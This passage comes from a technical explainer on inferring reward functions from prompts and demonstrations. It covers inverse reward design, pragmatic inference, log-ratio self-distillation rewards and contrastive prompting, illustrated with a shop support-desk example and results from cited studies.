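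When the robot plans for the worst case, the constant that behaviour leaves undetermined can change which candidate reward function looks worst. If the robot sets the value of one option to zero under every candidate, it will take that option unless another is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by setting the value of the average behaviour in training to zero. The support desk could do something similar by comparing each new reply with the replies the manager saw and approved.

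These experiments used simulated designers and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The error model was also simple and did not allow for a designer who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to do better if they asked the designer follow-up questions, an idea that active inverse reward design later developed.

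### The same rule for prompts

The rule carries over to prompts by analogy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on numerical rewards in grid worlds, not on text written for a language model. If c is the prompt, the corresponding rule is

P(c | r) = exp( β · V(r,c) ) / Σ exp( β · V(r,c′) )

where V(r,c) is the average reward r of the responses that the model writes with prompt c, and the sum runs over all the prompts c′ that the author might have written. The rule scores the behaviour a prompt produces and ignores its literal meaning, so it handles the rambling model correctly. "Use at most 40 words" produces 80-word replies, and it is therefore evidence that the manager likes 80-word replies.

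Suppose the manager could have written "be short", "cite policy" or "be helpful", and wants either brevity or replies that stick to policy. The developer runs the model with each prompt, scores the replies with each candidate reward and takes averages. With β at 2 and equal prior probabilities, the results are:

| Prompt | Value under brevity | Value under policy | P(prompt given brevity) | P(prompt given policy) | Probability of brevity, given the prompt |
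|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "be short" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% |
| "cite policy" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 23% |
| "be helpful" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 49% |

The exponential for "be short" under the brevity reward is exp(1.8), or 6.05. Dividing by the total for all three prompts, 10.10, gives 0.60. The same steps under the policy reward give 0.15, and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) is 80%. The developer learns almost nothing about the author's aim from "be helpful", because an author with either aim would have about the same reason to write it.

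The denominator also prevents an arbitrary constant added to the reward values from affecting the result. If the developer added 1 to every value in the brevity column, each exponential would grow by a factor of 7.4, and without the denominator brevity would look 7.4 times as likely whatever the manager wrote. Dividing by the denominator cancels this factor, so the last column stays the same.

The answer depends heavily on β. Given "be short", brevity is only 58% likely if β is 0.5, but over 99% likely if β is 10. If β is −2, meaning that the author favours prompts that work badly, the policy reward is 79% likely. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests, the developer cannot tell from the prompt which value of β is right, and so needs outside knowledge of how carefully the author works.

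The inference also depends on which other prompts the developer thinks the author considered. Suppose the three prompts are worth 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 under a third candidate reward, for courtesy. If the manager writes "be helpful", courtesy becomes the most likely aim, at 53%. Now suppose the manager could also have written "be polite", worth 0.9 under courtesy and 0.4 under each of the other two rewards. The probability of courtesy falls to 42%, because a manager who cared about it would probably have written "be polite" instead.

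People make the same inference in conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". Linguists call this reasoning pragmatic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their reward designer to the speaker.

The customer with the dangerous kettle is like the lava in the earlier example, a case the manager may not have considered when writing the prompt. One reward might always favour short replies, and another might favour them except when someone could get hurt. If none of the manager's test questions involved danger, the manager would be equally likely to write "be short" under either reward, so the prompt doesn't change the odds between them. This inference requires the developer to know or guess which questions the manager had in mind, since prompts rarely come with a list of them.

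No one can sum over every prompt an author might have written, especially as each one requires new responses from the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same difficulty with rewards, since each alternative meant solving another planning problem, and they tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sample of alternatives. The other proceeds as if the designer had supplied β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. For a prompt, this would mean treating the prompted model's responses as demonstrations. The second method takes far less computation, but it compares the observed behaviour with other possible behaviour instead of comparing the prompt with other prompts, so it would ignore that the manager could have written "be polite".

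### What the wording adds to the behaviour

Under this rule, two prompts that produce the same replies are equally good evidence of what the author wants, apart from any difference in how likely the author was to think of them. This seems to lose information. "Be short" and "our customers read these on their phones" might lead to identical replies, but the second also gives the manager's reason for wanting short ones.

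A prompt can contain both instructions and descriptions of what its author values. An instruction specifies what the model should do in the case at hand, such as offer this customer a refund. A description might state that keeping a loyal customer matters more than the price of a kettle. Many sentences are partly instruction and partly description.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, measured how much the wording of a request adds to what the choice alone shows about a person's preferences. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive. The choice alone suggests that the traveller may like expensive flights. The wording suggests that the traveller chose it for the airline and might still prefer a cheaper flight, other things being equal.

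The data came from a booking game between pairs of online workers. One player received a set of weights on eight flight features, such as price and number of stops, which the other player couldn't see, and described the best of three flights to them. The second player then faced new sets of flights and earned more by choosing correctly without asking for another description. This gave the first player a reason to reveal general preferences as well as identify a flight. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games.

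The observation model mixes two reasons for saying something. If u is the utterance and r the traveller's reward,

P(u | r) = α · P_action(u | r) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | r)

P_action is high for utterances that lead a listener to the best flight on offer, and P_reward is high for utterances that describe the traveller's preferences. Lin and colleagues set α at 0.5 and tested the inferred weights by using them to pick the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Weights inferred from the indicated flight alone gave the right answer 52.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the wording alone and 59.1% for both. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would give 60.2%.

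So the wording was more informative than the choice, and combining them added just over a point. The comparison probably understates the value of the choice slightly, because travellers did not click on a flight. The system had to infer from their words which one they meant, and it picked the right flight only 74% of the time. The test also used only the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The preferences of less articulate travellers might be harder to infer.

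Lin and colleagues found that wording helped most when there were few utterances. People tended to repeat the same strong preferences, while each new choice of flight carried some information about all eight features, so the choices became more useful as the game went on. A support desk with a single prompt is like the first round of the game. If the manager adds sample replies over several months, the replies may reveal trade-offs that the manager never put into words.

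A method that correctly relied on either the wording or the choice in each round would have reached 62.9%, but it is hard to tell which to rely on for a particular sentence. A request for "the cheap JetBlue flight" might express a liking for JetBlue or just identify a flight that is attractive for other reasons.

### How far ahead the author was thinking

During a postal strike, the manager adds "apologise for the late delivery" to the prompt. The manager is thinking only about that week, so a developer who reads the line as a general preference will wrongly infer that the manager generally wants apologies.

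Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, represent this with a horizon H, the number of decisions that the speaker expects the listener to make. In their simulations, a guide advises someone who picks mushrooms. There are nine kinds, which combine three colours with three textures, and each colour or texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. The guide can see the three mushrooms in the first patch but not those in later patches, and chooses what to say by its usefulness:

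usefulness = (expected reward in the first patch) + (H − 1) · (average expected reward in later patches)

An instruction names one kind of mushroom. A literal listener takes that kind if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of a single feature, such as blue being worth −2. Guides with short horizons often gave instructions, or exaggerated a feature's value to steer the listener towards the right mushroom. Guides with a horizon H above 2 used only descriptions.

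A listener can run this model in reverse to infer the values behind what the guide says. In the simulations, this helped most when the guide was thinking only of the first patch and the listener knew it. A listener who assumed that such a guide was planning further ahead generalised too much and did worse than one who took everything literally. A listener who inferred H together with the values drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this loss. The form of the advice is evidence about H, because a guide who offers a description is probably thinking about more than one patch.

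Human guides behaved roughly as the model predicts. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice to imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. The participants could see only the first patch. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

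The table shows how well different listeners did with this advice. The middle column gives the average value of the mushrooms they would pick across all possible patches, where perfect choices would average 1.75. The last column gives how far they fell short of perfect choices over 25 picks when they also learned from experience.

| How the listener read the advice | Average value per pick | Total shortfall over 25 picks |
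|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assuming a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assuming a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knowing the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferring the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener with no advice fell short by 12.14, so even a literal reading was much better than no advice. Assuming a horizon of 4 did little harm here, because it was badly wrong for only the third or so of participants' advice that was meant for tourists with a single patch to visit. It did more harm in the simulations, where every misread guide had a horizon of 1. Assuming a horizon of 1 did more harm than assuming 4 with the participants' advice. Inferring the horizon gave slightly better picks than knowing it, apparently because people's word choices did not exactly follow the theory.

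Behind these averages, the results differed greatly between the two kinds of advice. Inferring the values behind the words earned 0.42 more per pick than a literal reading for instructions, but 0.07 less for descriptions. An instruction is useless to a literal listener when the named mushroom is missing, so working out why the guide recommended it helps a lot. An instruction can also hold back a literal listener who does find the mushroom. In 57% of the instructions, the named mushroom was the best in that patch but not the best kind overall, and a literal listener would go on taking it even after learning of a better one.

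For descriptions, the problem was that the observation model assumed guides say whatever leads to good picks, whether or not it is true. Participants almost always told the truth, but when a guide said that spots were worth 1, the modelled listener still treated a value of 2 as quite possible. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model of the speaker.

This is a reason to treat statements of values in a prompt differently from instructions. If the manager writes that the shop values courtesy, the developer may do best to believe it. With an instruction such as "apologise for the late delivery", the developer has more to gain from asking what the apology was for, while allowing that it may have been meant for one bad week. However, mushrooms with two visible features are a very simple case, and the participants had been told exactly what each feature was worth.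 A shop manager may not know the shop's goals as clearly.

### When the author means only what they wrote

Some authors don't intend anything beyond their literal words. A manager who writes "be short" may not have thought about politeness, in which case the absence of "be polite" isn't evidence of how much courtesy matters. A good interpreter would learn this from experience and stop inferring more than the words state.

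Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether three language models released in 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) do so. The models built structures from coloured blocks by following instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. For example, after an instruction to stack three green blocks, "build a yellow stack" suggests that the yellow stack should also have three. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when this natural guess was correct. For another, Literal Lisa, the guess was wrong in 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn that the guess was less reliable for Lisa.

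GPT made the natural guess 98% of the time with Pia and 79% with Lisa. Gemini fell from 88.8% to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. None of the models became less confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they were not simply treating her as unreliable.

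In another experiment, the models could ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, an error lost 10 and a question lost 5. The best strategy is to ask Lisa questions but not Pia. The models can safely fill in what Pia omits, so asking her wastes 5 points. With Lisa, the natural guess is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5.

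No model came close to this strategy. GPT asked almost no questions of either speaker and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, averaging 11.75 questions with Pia and 12 with Lisa, while Claude averaged 8.5 and 9.5. Gemini and Claude were more accurate than GPT, at 85.6% and 89.4%, but they asked Pia many questions whose answers they could have guessed. In a related study, the people who asked any questions did so on 27.5% of Pia's instructions and 37.1% of Lisa's, even though they never received an answer.

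Filling in a missing colour is a much smaller task than inferring a reward, and newer models may adapt better. Still, a language model asked what a prompt's author wanted may not adjust to that author's habits, even when it has been shown that its earlier guesses were wrong. It may also misjudge what those habits are. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three correctly identified Pia as easier to follow, but they attributed this to Lisa leaving out information more often, when both speakers had left out the same amount.

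## Reading a reward from the change a prompt makes to a model

A developer can get a reward from the support desk's prompt without first working out what its author meant, by using the log-ratio reward introduced earlier:

r(x,y) = log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x)

The developer computes it by running the model over a finished reply twice, once with the prompt or demonstration c in the context and once without, and subtracting the second log-probability from the first. This requires no training, and the reply can come from anywhere, including another model or a human agent. However, the developer needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text it did not write.

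The observation models above compare the prompt with others the manager might have written. The log-ratio uses only the prompt they did write, so it takes much less computation. But it treats every effect the prompt has on the model as something the manager wanted, including side effects they never noticed.

### Scoring each token

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward splits in the same way. Suppose a reply begins "Sorry, we can't", and treat this as three tokens:

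| Token | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| we | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| can't | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Whole phrase | 0.27 | 0.09 | 3 | 1.10 |

The prompt makes the phrase three times as likely, so the token rewards add up to log 3, or about 1.10. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that these rewards differ from token to token, whereas a single score for the whole reply gives every token the same credit. Dividing the total among the tokens this way is a convention, as is any division of a total score.

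The reward is a sum over tokens, so a long reply can outscore a short one just by having more tokens in the prompted style. Averaging instead removes this effect, but the average lacks the link to KL-regularised training that justifies using the log-ratio.

### How Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning justifies the reward

Shenfeld and colleagues derive the log-ratio reward for their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, in which a model with a demonstration in its context teaches the same model without one. They treat training as a series of steps. If π_k is the model at step k, the next model should maximise the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from π_k. If π*_{k+1} is the best next model, the identity derived earlier gives the reward as β log( π*_{k+1}(y|x) / π_k(y|x) ), plus a constant for each question. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, nobody knows π*_{k+1}. Shenfeld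 and colleagues fill the gap with what they call the In-Context Assumption:

π*_{k+1}(y|x) ≈ π(y|x,c)

A model with an expert's demonstration in its context behaves roughly like the best model that one step of training could produce. Substituting this into the formula and dropping β and the constant leaves the log-ratio reward, with π_k as the reference model. The paper then shows that raising the expected reward moves the student, on average, in the same direction as reducing its KL divergence from the prompted model. The training code therefore only has to match the student's probabilities to the prompted model's, without computing an explicit reward.

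Since the reference is the current model, the reward shrinks toward zero during training. Reply C to the kettle question starts with a reward of 0.92. Once the student gives it a probability of 0.5, as the prompted model does, its reward is zero. A developer who wants a reward that stays fixed has to save the original model and the prompt, and compute the ratio of the probabilities that model gives a reply with and without the prompt.

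The assumption is that the prompted model earns nearly as much reward as the best policy would and is no further from the current model than it needs to be. The tool-use test described earlier supports both parts, since the model with a demonstration always picked the right tool and stayed closer to the base model than a fine-tuned model did. Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the prompted model's reasoning traces and found them all valid, which suggests that the model was doing more than copying. The evidence on closeness is weaker because the test compared the prompted model with only one alternative, and some other model might do equally well while staying even closer to the base model.

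Each demonstration in that test answered the same request that the model then had to answer. Shenfeld and colleagues present this as a strength, arguing that a demonstration chosen for each question conveys intent more precisely than one fixed prompt.

Students trained this way learned new facts better than fine-tuned models and forgot less. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned science questions, tool use and medical questions one after another, it kept each skill while learning the next. With fine-tuning, performance on earlier skills fell as soon as training moved to the next skill.

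Another experiment used medical answers without reasoning. The starting model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, reasons at length before it answers. It got 31.2% of the questions right, using an average of 4,612 tokens. Fine-tuning on the bare answers cut its responses to 3,273 tokens and its accuracy to 23.5%. Self-distillation from the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7%, with 4,180 tokens. The prompted model had picked up the content of the demonstrations without most of their brevity. The experimenters wanted this, but the shop's samples may be short on purpose. How much of their brevity reaches the reward depends on how the model responds to examples, which the shop does not control.

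### One prompt for every question

A support desk normally uses one prompt for all its customers. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* tests this case with two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before every user's message. One was for multiple-choice medical questions and the other for judging whether a statement breaks safety rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 test questions for each task. "Fixed outputs" means training on text the prompted model wrote, and "own outputs" means training on text the student wrote, with the prompted model's probabilities as the target.

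| Task and model | No prompt | With the prompt | Trained on fixed outputs | Trained on own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

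In five of the six cases, the prompt itself added four to seven points, far less than the 58 points that a matching demonstration added in the tool-use test. A general prompt can still provide a useful training signal, but the model it produces is far from an ideal policy.

The students did better than the prompted models they were learning from, which is surprising because the method aims only to match them. One likely reason is that this kind of training concentrates on the tokens the prompted model makes most probable, so a student may give the prompted model's most probable answer more consistently than the prompted model does. Training on questions from the training sets of the same datasets may also have helped.

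Freezing the teacher, rather than letting its weights change along with the student's, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.8% on the medical task and from 18.8% to 53.9% on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Shenfeld and colleagues compromise by making the teacher's weights a running average of the student's. The accuracy results give a developer who wants a stable reward another reason to freeze both models in the ratio.

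Examples taken from other questions can also make a model worse. In the same work, putting a model's earlier problems and solutions into its context lowered its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 75.1% to 70.5%. Accuracy rose to 77.4% when the context instead contained general lessons the model had extracted from those solutions. Nobody had checked the solutions, so some were probably wrong, and a shop's hand-picked replies should be better examples. Even so, a log-ratio computed from the raw solutions would have rewarded the changes that lowered accuracy.

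### What the reward adds to the prompt

Training on the log-ratio reward does not always achieve more than the prompt itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that if the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight, the objective simplifies to

E[ log( π(y|x,c) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −KL( π ‖ π(·|x,c) )

where the average on the left is over replies from π, the model in training. The reference model's log-probabilities appear in both terms on the left and cancel. The right-hand side is highest when π equals the prompted model, so the developer gets back the model they already had, minus the cost of including the prompt each time. The reward adds something only if the developer gives it more weight, applies it to a different model or combines it with another reward.

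**More weight.** If the reward has weight λ, the best policy becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π(y|x,c) / π_ref(y|x) )^λ

A weight between 0 and 1 gives a mixture of the reference and prompted models. A weight above 1 goes past the prompted model, away from the reference model, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. Doubling the weight has the same effect as halving β did for the kettle replies.

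Yang and colleagues tested this with teachers trained by reinforcement learning instead of created with a prompt. They trained several copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each in its own domain, and used the log-ratios between these specialists and the original model to train one new student. With λ above 1, the student outperformed all the specialists on mathematics and programming tests, and no other method they compared produced a student that did.

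The gain does not seem reliable. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of extrapolation on four pairs of models, and the student ended up below its teacher every time. They attribute this partly to noise. Training estimates the reward from one sampled token at a time, and the extra weight adds a variance proportional to (λ − 1)², which remains even when the student matches the teacher. When they instead extrapolated the model's internal activations at every layer, the students came close to their teachers or beat them on all four pairs. But a direction in one model's activations does not give a score for a piece of text, so a developer could not use it to rank replies from another source.

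A change of context can also produce a log-ratio worth amplifying. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had a larger model score a student's partial solution to a mathematics problem twice, once with the full problem and once with one of its conditions masked. In one problem, the student was about to state the order of 3 modulo 1000, which is 100. With the full problem, the larger model assigned 59.7% to 4, the first digit of the wrong answer 400, and 31.1% to 1, the first digit of the right answer. With the condition masked, these probabilities were 89.6% and 1.0%, so the right digit depended far more on the condition. Raising the weight on the log-ratio from 1 to 1.2 put the right digit ahead, at 49.0% against 43.8%.

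Luo and colleagues repeated this comparison at 200 points in students' solutions, with a valid next step and an invalid one at each. The larger model scored the invalid step higher in 27% of cases. The extra weight reduced this to 16%, while masking random text of the same length reduced it only to 25.5%. Students trained with the extra signal gained an average of 1.5 to 2 points across six mathematics tests. This setting suits extrapolation because a correct solution can hardly follow a problem's conditions too closely, whereas a support desk's replies can easily be too brief or too polite.

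Extra weight also makes it harder to generate a reply one token at a time. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5 whether or not the prompt is present. "Yes" ends the reply. "Sorry" has two possible continuations, which are equally likely without the prompt but have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with it. Both first tokens have zero reward, so a rule that reweights each token separately leaves "Sorry" at 50%. Reweighting whole replies with λ = 2 raises it to 62%, because one of its continuations has a high reward. This problem doesn't occur with λ = 1, because the prompted model's first-token probabilities already account for the possible continuations.

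*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by generating several partial answers in chunks and keeping those with the best scores so far. The reward compares two general prompts, one introducing an answer with excellent reasoning and the other an answer with wrong reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 57% right with ordinary beam search, 61% with the reward at a weight of 0.25 and 64% at a weight of 0.7. On graduate-level science questions, it got 24.7% with ordinary beam search, 31.3% at the lower weight and 23.5% at the higher weight. The best weight therefore depends on the task, and finding it requires an independent measure of quality.

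A model trained to imitate a prompted model also picks up that model's weaknesses. Using the log-ratio as a reward may avoid this, because it contains only the difference that the prompt makes. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, with reinforcement learning in place of a prompt. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. A larger student model already scored 56.7%, and training it to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%. The student improved to 63.1% when the reward was the log-ratio between the small model after and before reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point. Another student rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight processors.

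The scale of the reward was a problem here too, because the size of the log-ratio depends on the β used to train the small model, and nobody can recover β from the two versions of the model. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the student's penalty as they go, raising it by 1% when the average reward on the student's text is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative.

The choice of reference model also affects transfer. When Yang and colleagues trained a small student from a large teacher, they got better results by comparing the teacher with its own earlier version than with the student. A ratio between a large model and a small one includes every difference between them, most of which has nothing to do with the training. With a prompt, the developer can always get the right comparison by removing the prompt. A prompt's effect may not transfer as well as the effect of reinforcement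 learning, though, because rewards implicit in a model's probabilities tend to generalise less well than separately trained reward models.

The log-ratio could also add detail that another reward lacks. For example, a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem but not identify which steps deserve credit. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining the two signals. In one, RLSD, whether the final answer is correct determines if a solution's tokens should become more or less likely, and the log-ratio between the model with and without a correct solution in its context determines by how much. On a 4-billion-parameter model, RLSD did worse than using the final answer alone on all six mathematics tests, scoring 13.3% against 15.0% on AIME 2024. Kim, Jeon and colleagues then inverted the ratio for correct answers, giving extra credit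 to tokens that the solution in context made less likely, and the AIME 2024 score rose to 22.5%.

### Predictable from the prompt, but not necessarily good

It is surprising that reversing the reward should help. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain it by looking at what the log-ratio measures. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives

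log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x) = log P(c|x,y) − log P(c|x)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the context. The right-hand side measures how much more likely the context becomes once the reply is seen. Suppose that one support desk in ten uses the shop's prompt, and that the probabilities without the prompt are averages over all desks. Someone who sees Reply C should raise their estimate that the desk uses the prompt from 10% to 25%, and someone who sees Reply A should lower it to 4%. The reward favours replies that reveal the prompt, which may or may not be good replies.

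Some of the student models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." even though they had been given no text. They did this because the teacher, which had been given one, often began that way. The researchers suppressed these phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training, but they regard this as a stopgap.

The effect is more damaging in mathematics. Shen and colleagues computed token rewards with a verified solution as the context. Words such as "Given" and "holds", which fit a solution whose outcome is known, got high rewards. "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" got low ones, some below −20, because a model that has seen the solution has no reason to reconsider. The reward therefore discourages a student without the solution from reconsidering when it needs to.

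They trained five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on a reward for correct final answers, with and without the log-ratio. Adding the log-ratio lowered every model's average score on five mathematics tests, from 57.4% to 30.6% for Qwen3-8B. Their alternative, Anti-Self-Distillation, reverses the sign, limits how much any token can gain and switches the term off when the teacher's predictions become too certain. It raised Qwen3-8B's score to 65.7% and beat the final-answer reward on all five models, by 2.1 to 11.5 points. On a 4-billion-parameter model, reversing the sign without the limit scored 49.5%, below the 51.3% for the final-answer reward alone and the 62.8% for the full method.

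Shen and colleagues also describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged only if the potential is the same at the end of every reply. Here, Reply C ends with a total of 0.92 and Reply A with −0.92, so the reward does change which replies score higher.

A result by Kim, Jeon and colleagues helps identify what goes wrong. Suppose the context conveyed only that the answer will be correct. A token's log-ratio would then be the logarithm of a fraction, the chance of success after that token divided by the average chance. If a token led to a correct answer 60% of the time and the average was 40%, its reward would be log 1.5, or 0.41. This would be an excellent reward, and reversing it would favour tokens that make success less likely. The reversal could still help by encouraging the model to explore unusual routes that happened to work. But it may also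 help because a worked solution reveals one particular route as well as the fact of success, which makes it a poor substitute for that fact alone.

These results don't mean that the support desk should reverse its reward. In both studies, a program checked the final answers, so tokens that merely differed from the solution could not keep earning credit on their own. The support desk has no such check for courtesy, and reversing the sign would give the brusque Reply A the highest score.

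Part of a log-ratio can also be unrelated to the question. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) identifies tokens that stay likely under the teacher even when it is given a mismatched input, and subtracts a baseline to remove this generic part of the reward. For a mathematics problem, what remains should be closer to the reasoning that the problem needs. But if a support desk manager wants every customer to get a courteous reply, courtesy is part of what is generic, and a comparison with other customers' questions would remove the reward for it.

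### Errors in the prompted model

Even if a prompt expresses its author's aim perfectly, the model may not carry it out. A demonstration does not give a model abilities it lacks, and scoring text is harder when another model began it. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the student's next step was wrong at 60 of the 200 points, and at 49 of those 60 the larger model scored the invalid step above the valid one. Its scores were least reliable where the student most needed correction, because it tended to continue in the direction the student had already taken.

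Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, propose a different target because the prompted model is often not an oracle. They multiply each of the prompted model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the unknown true reward. This keeps the model's general behaviour but shifts it towards better replies. Measured by expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the prompted model, the new target is never worse than the prompted model and usually better.

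The difficulty is finding r. Yu and colleagues' training procedure samples one reply from the prompted model and one from the student, and treats the prompted model's reply as better. If the student already matched the prompted model, both replies would come from the same distribution and the training would have no effect on average. The procedure therefore provides no information about which of the prompted model's replies are bad. It had the best average results of the methods they compared on mathematics and tool use, and trained more stably than earlier versions of self-distillation. Those gains probably come more from the stability than from any information about the true reward.

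### How the choice of context changes the reward

Two contexts with the same purpose can produce different rewards. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's weights, the training problems and the training method the same, and varied only what the teacher could see about each mathematics problem. The table gives the student's average score on three competitions, using its best checkpoint for each.

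| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General way to frame the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The full solution worked best for the smallest model. For the two larger models, a hint about the category did slightly better, with an average length of 18 tokens against 657 for a full solution. Most of these differences are small, and several come from a single training run. When Tian and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with different random seeds, the framing and the category hint still beat the full solution on average for the two larger models.

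They also measured how far each context moved the teacher's predictions from those of the untrained student. The full solution moved them furthest at every size, but it produced the best student only at the smallest size. A large log-ratio therefore shows that a context strongly affects the model, but it is weak evidence that the effect is useful. The choice of context also changed which problems the students could solve, even when their overall scores were similar.

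The shop can likewise choose to put its sample replies, a list of rules, or one sentence about what its customers need in the context. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the context can also contain feedback on a finished attempt, so the shop could comment on each reply after seeing it. With sample replies in the context, the reward would favor their phrasing as well as their courtesy. With a sentence about customers reading on their phones, it would favor whatever the model associates with phones, which may include emoji as well as brevity. If a reply scores well under one version and badly under another, at least part of its score comes from the wording of the context rather than the aim the versions share.

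## Training a reward model on outputs from contrasting prompts

To score a reply with the log-ratio reward, a developer needs the support desk model's own probabilities for that reply. A developer can avoid this by using the prompt to produce training data for a separate reward model. For each customer question x, they sample one reply under a prompt that asks for the wanted quality, and another under a prompt that asks for its opposite or under no prompt at all. They label the first reply, y⁺, as preferred and the second, y⁻, as rejected, so nobody has to read and compare the two. They then train a network r to minimise the average over all pairs of

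−log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) )

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The sigmoid of the difference in scores is the probability that the reward assigns to the label, so the loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose the network scores a courteous reply 1.2 and a brusque one 0.4, a difference of 0.8. The probability of the label is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the courteous reply's score relative to the brusque one's in proportion to one minus the probability, so the adjustment is more than twice as large when the order is wrong.

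Cai and colleagues call this approach contrastive prompting. They distinguish it from contrastive scoring, which takes a single reply and compares its probabilities under both prompts. Contrastive prompting needs only text, so it works with a model whose probabilities the developer can't see. But the model has to follow the prompts well enough for its replies to differ. Contrastive scoring may still detect a shift in the probabilities when the text stays the same.

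### The reward that the pairs imply

With enough pairs, both approaches lead to the same reward. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, prove this with Bayes' rule. Call the model under the wanted prompt π⁺ and the model under the other prompt π⁻. Given two replies y and y′, the chance that y came from π⁺ and y′ from π⁻ is proportional to π⁺(y|x)π⁻(y′|x), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to π⁺(y′|x)π⁻(y|x). The label prefers y in the first case and y′ in the second. Setting the resulting probability equal to σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) and solving gives

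r(x,y) = log( π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) ) + C(x)

where C(x) is the same for every reply to a question.

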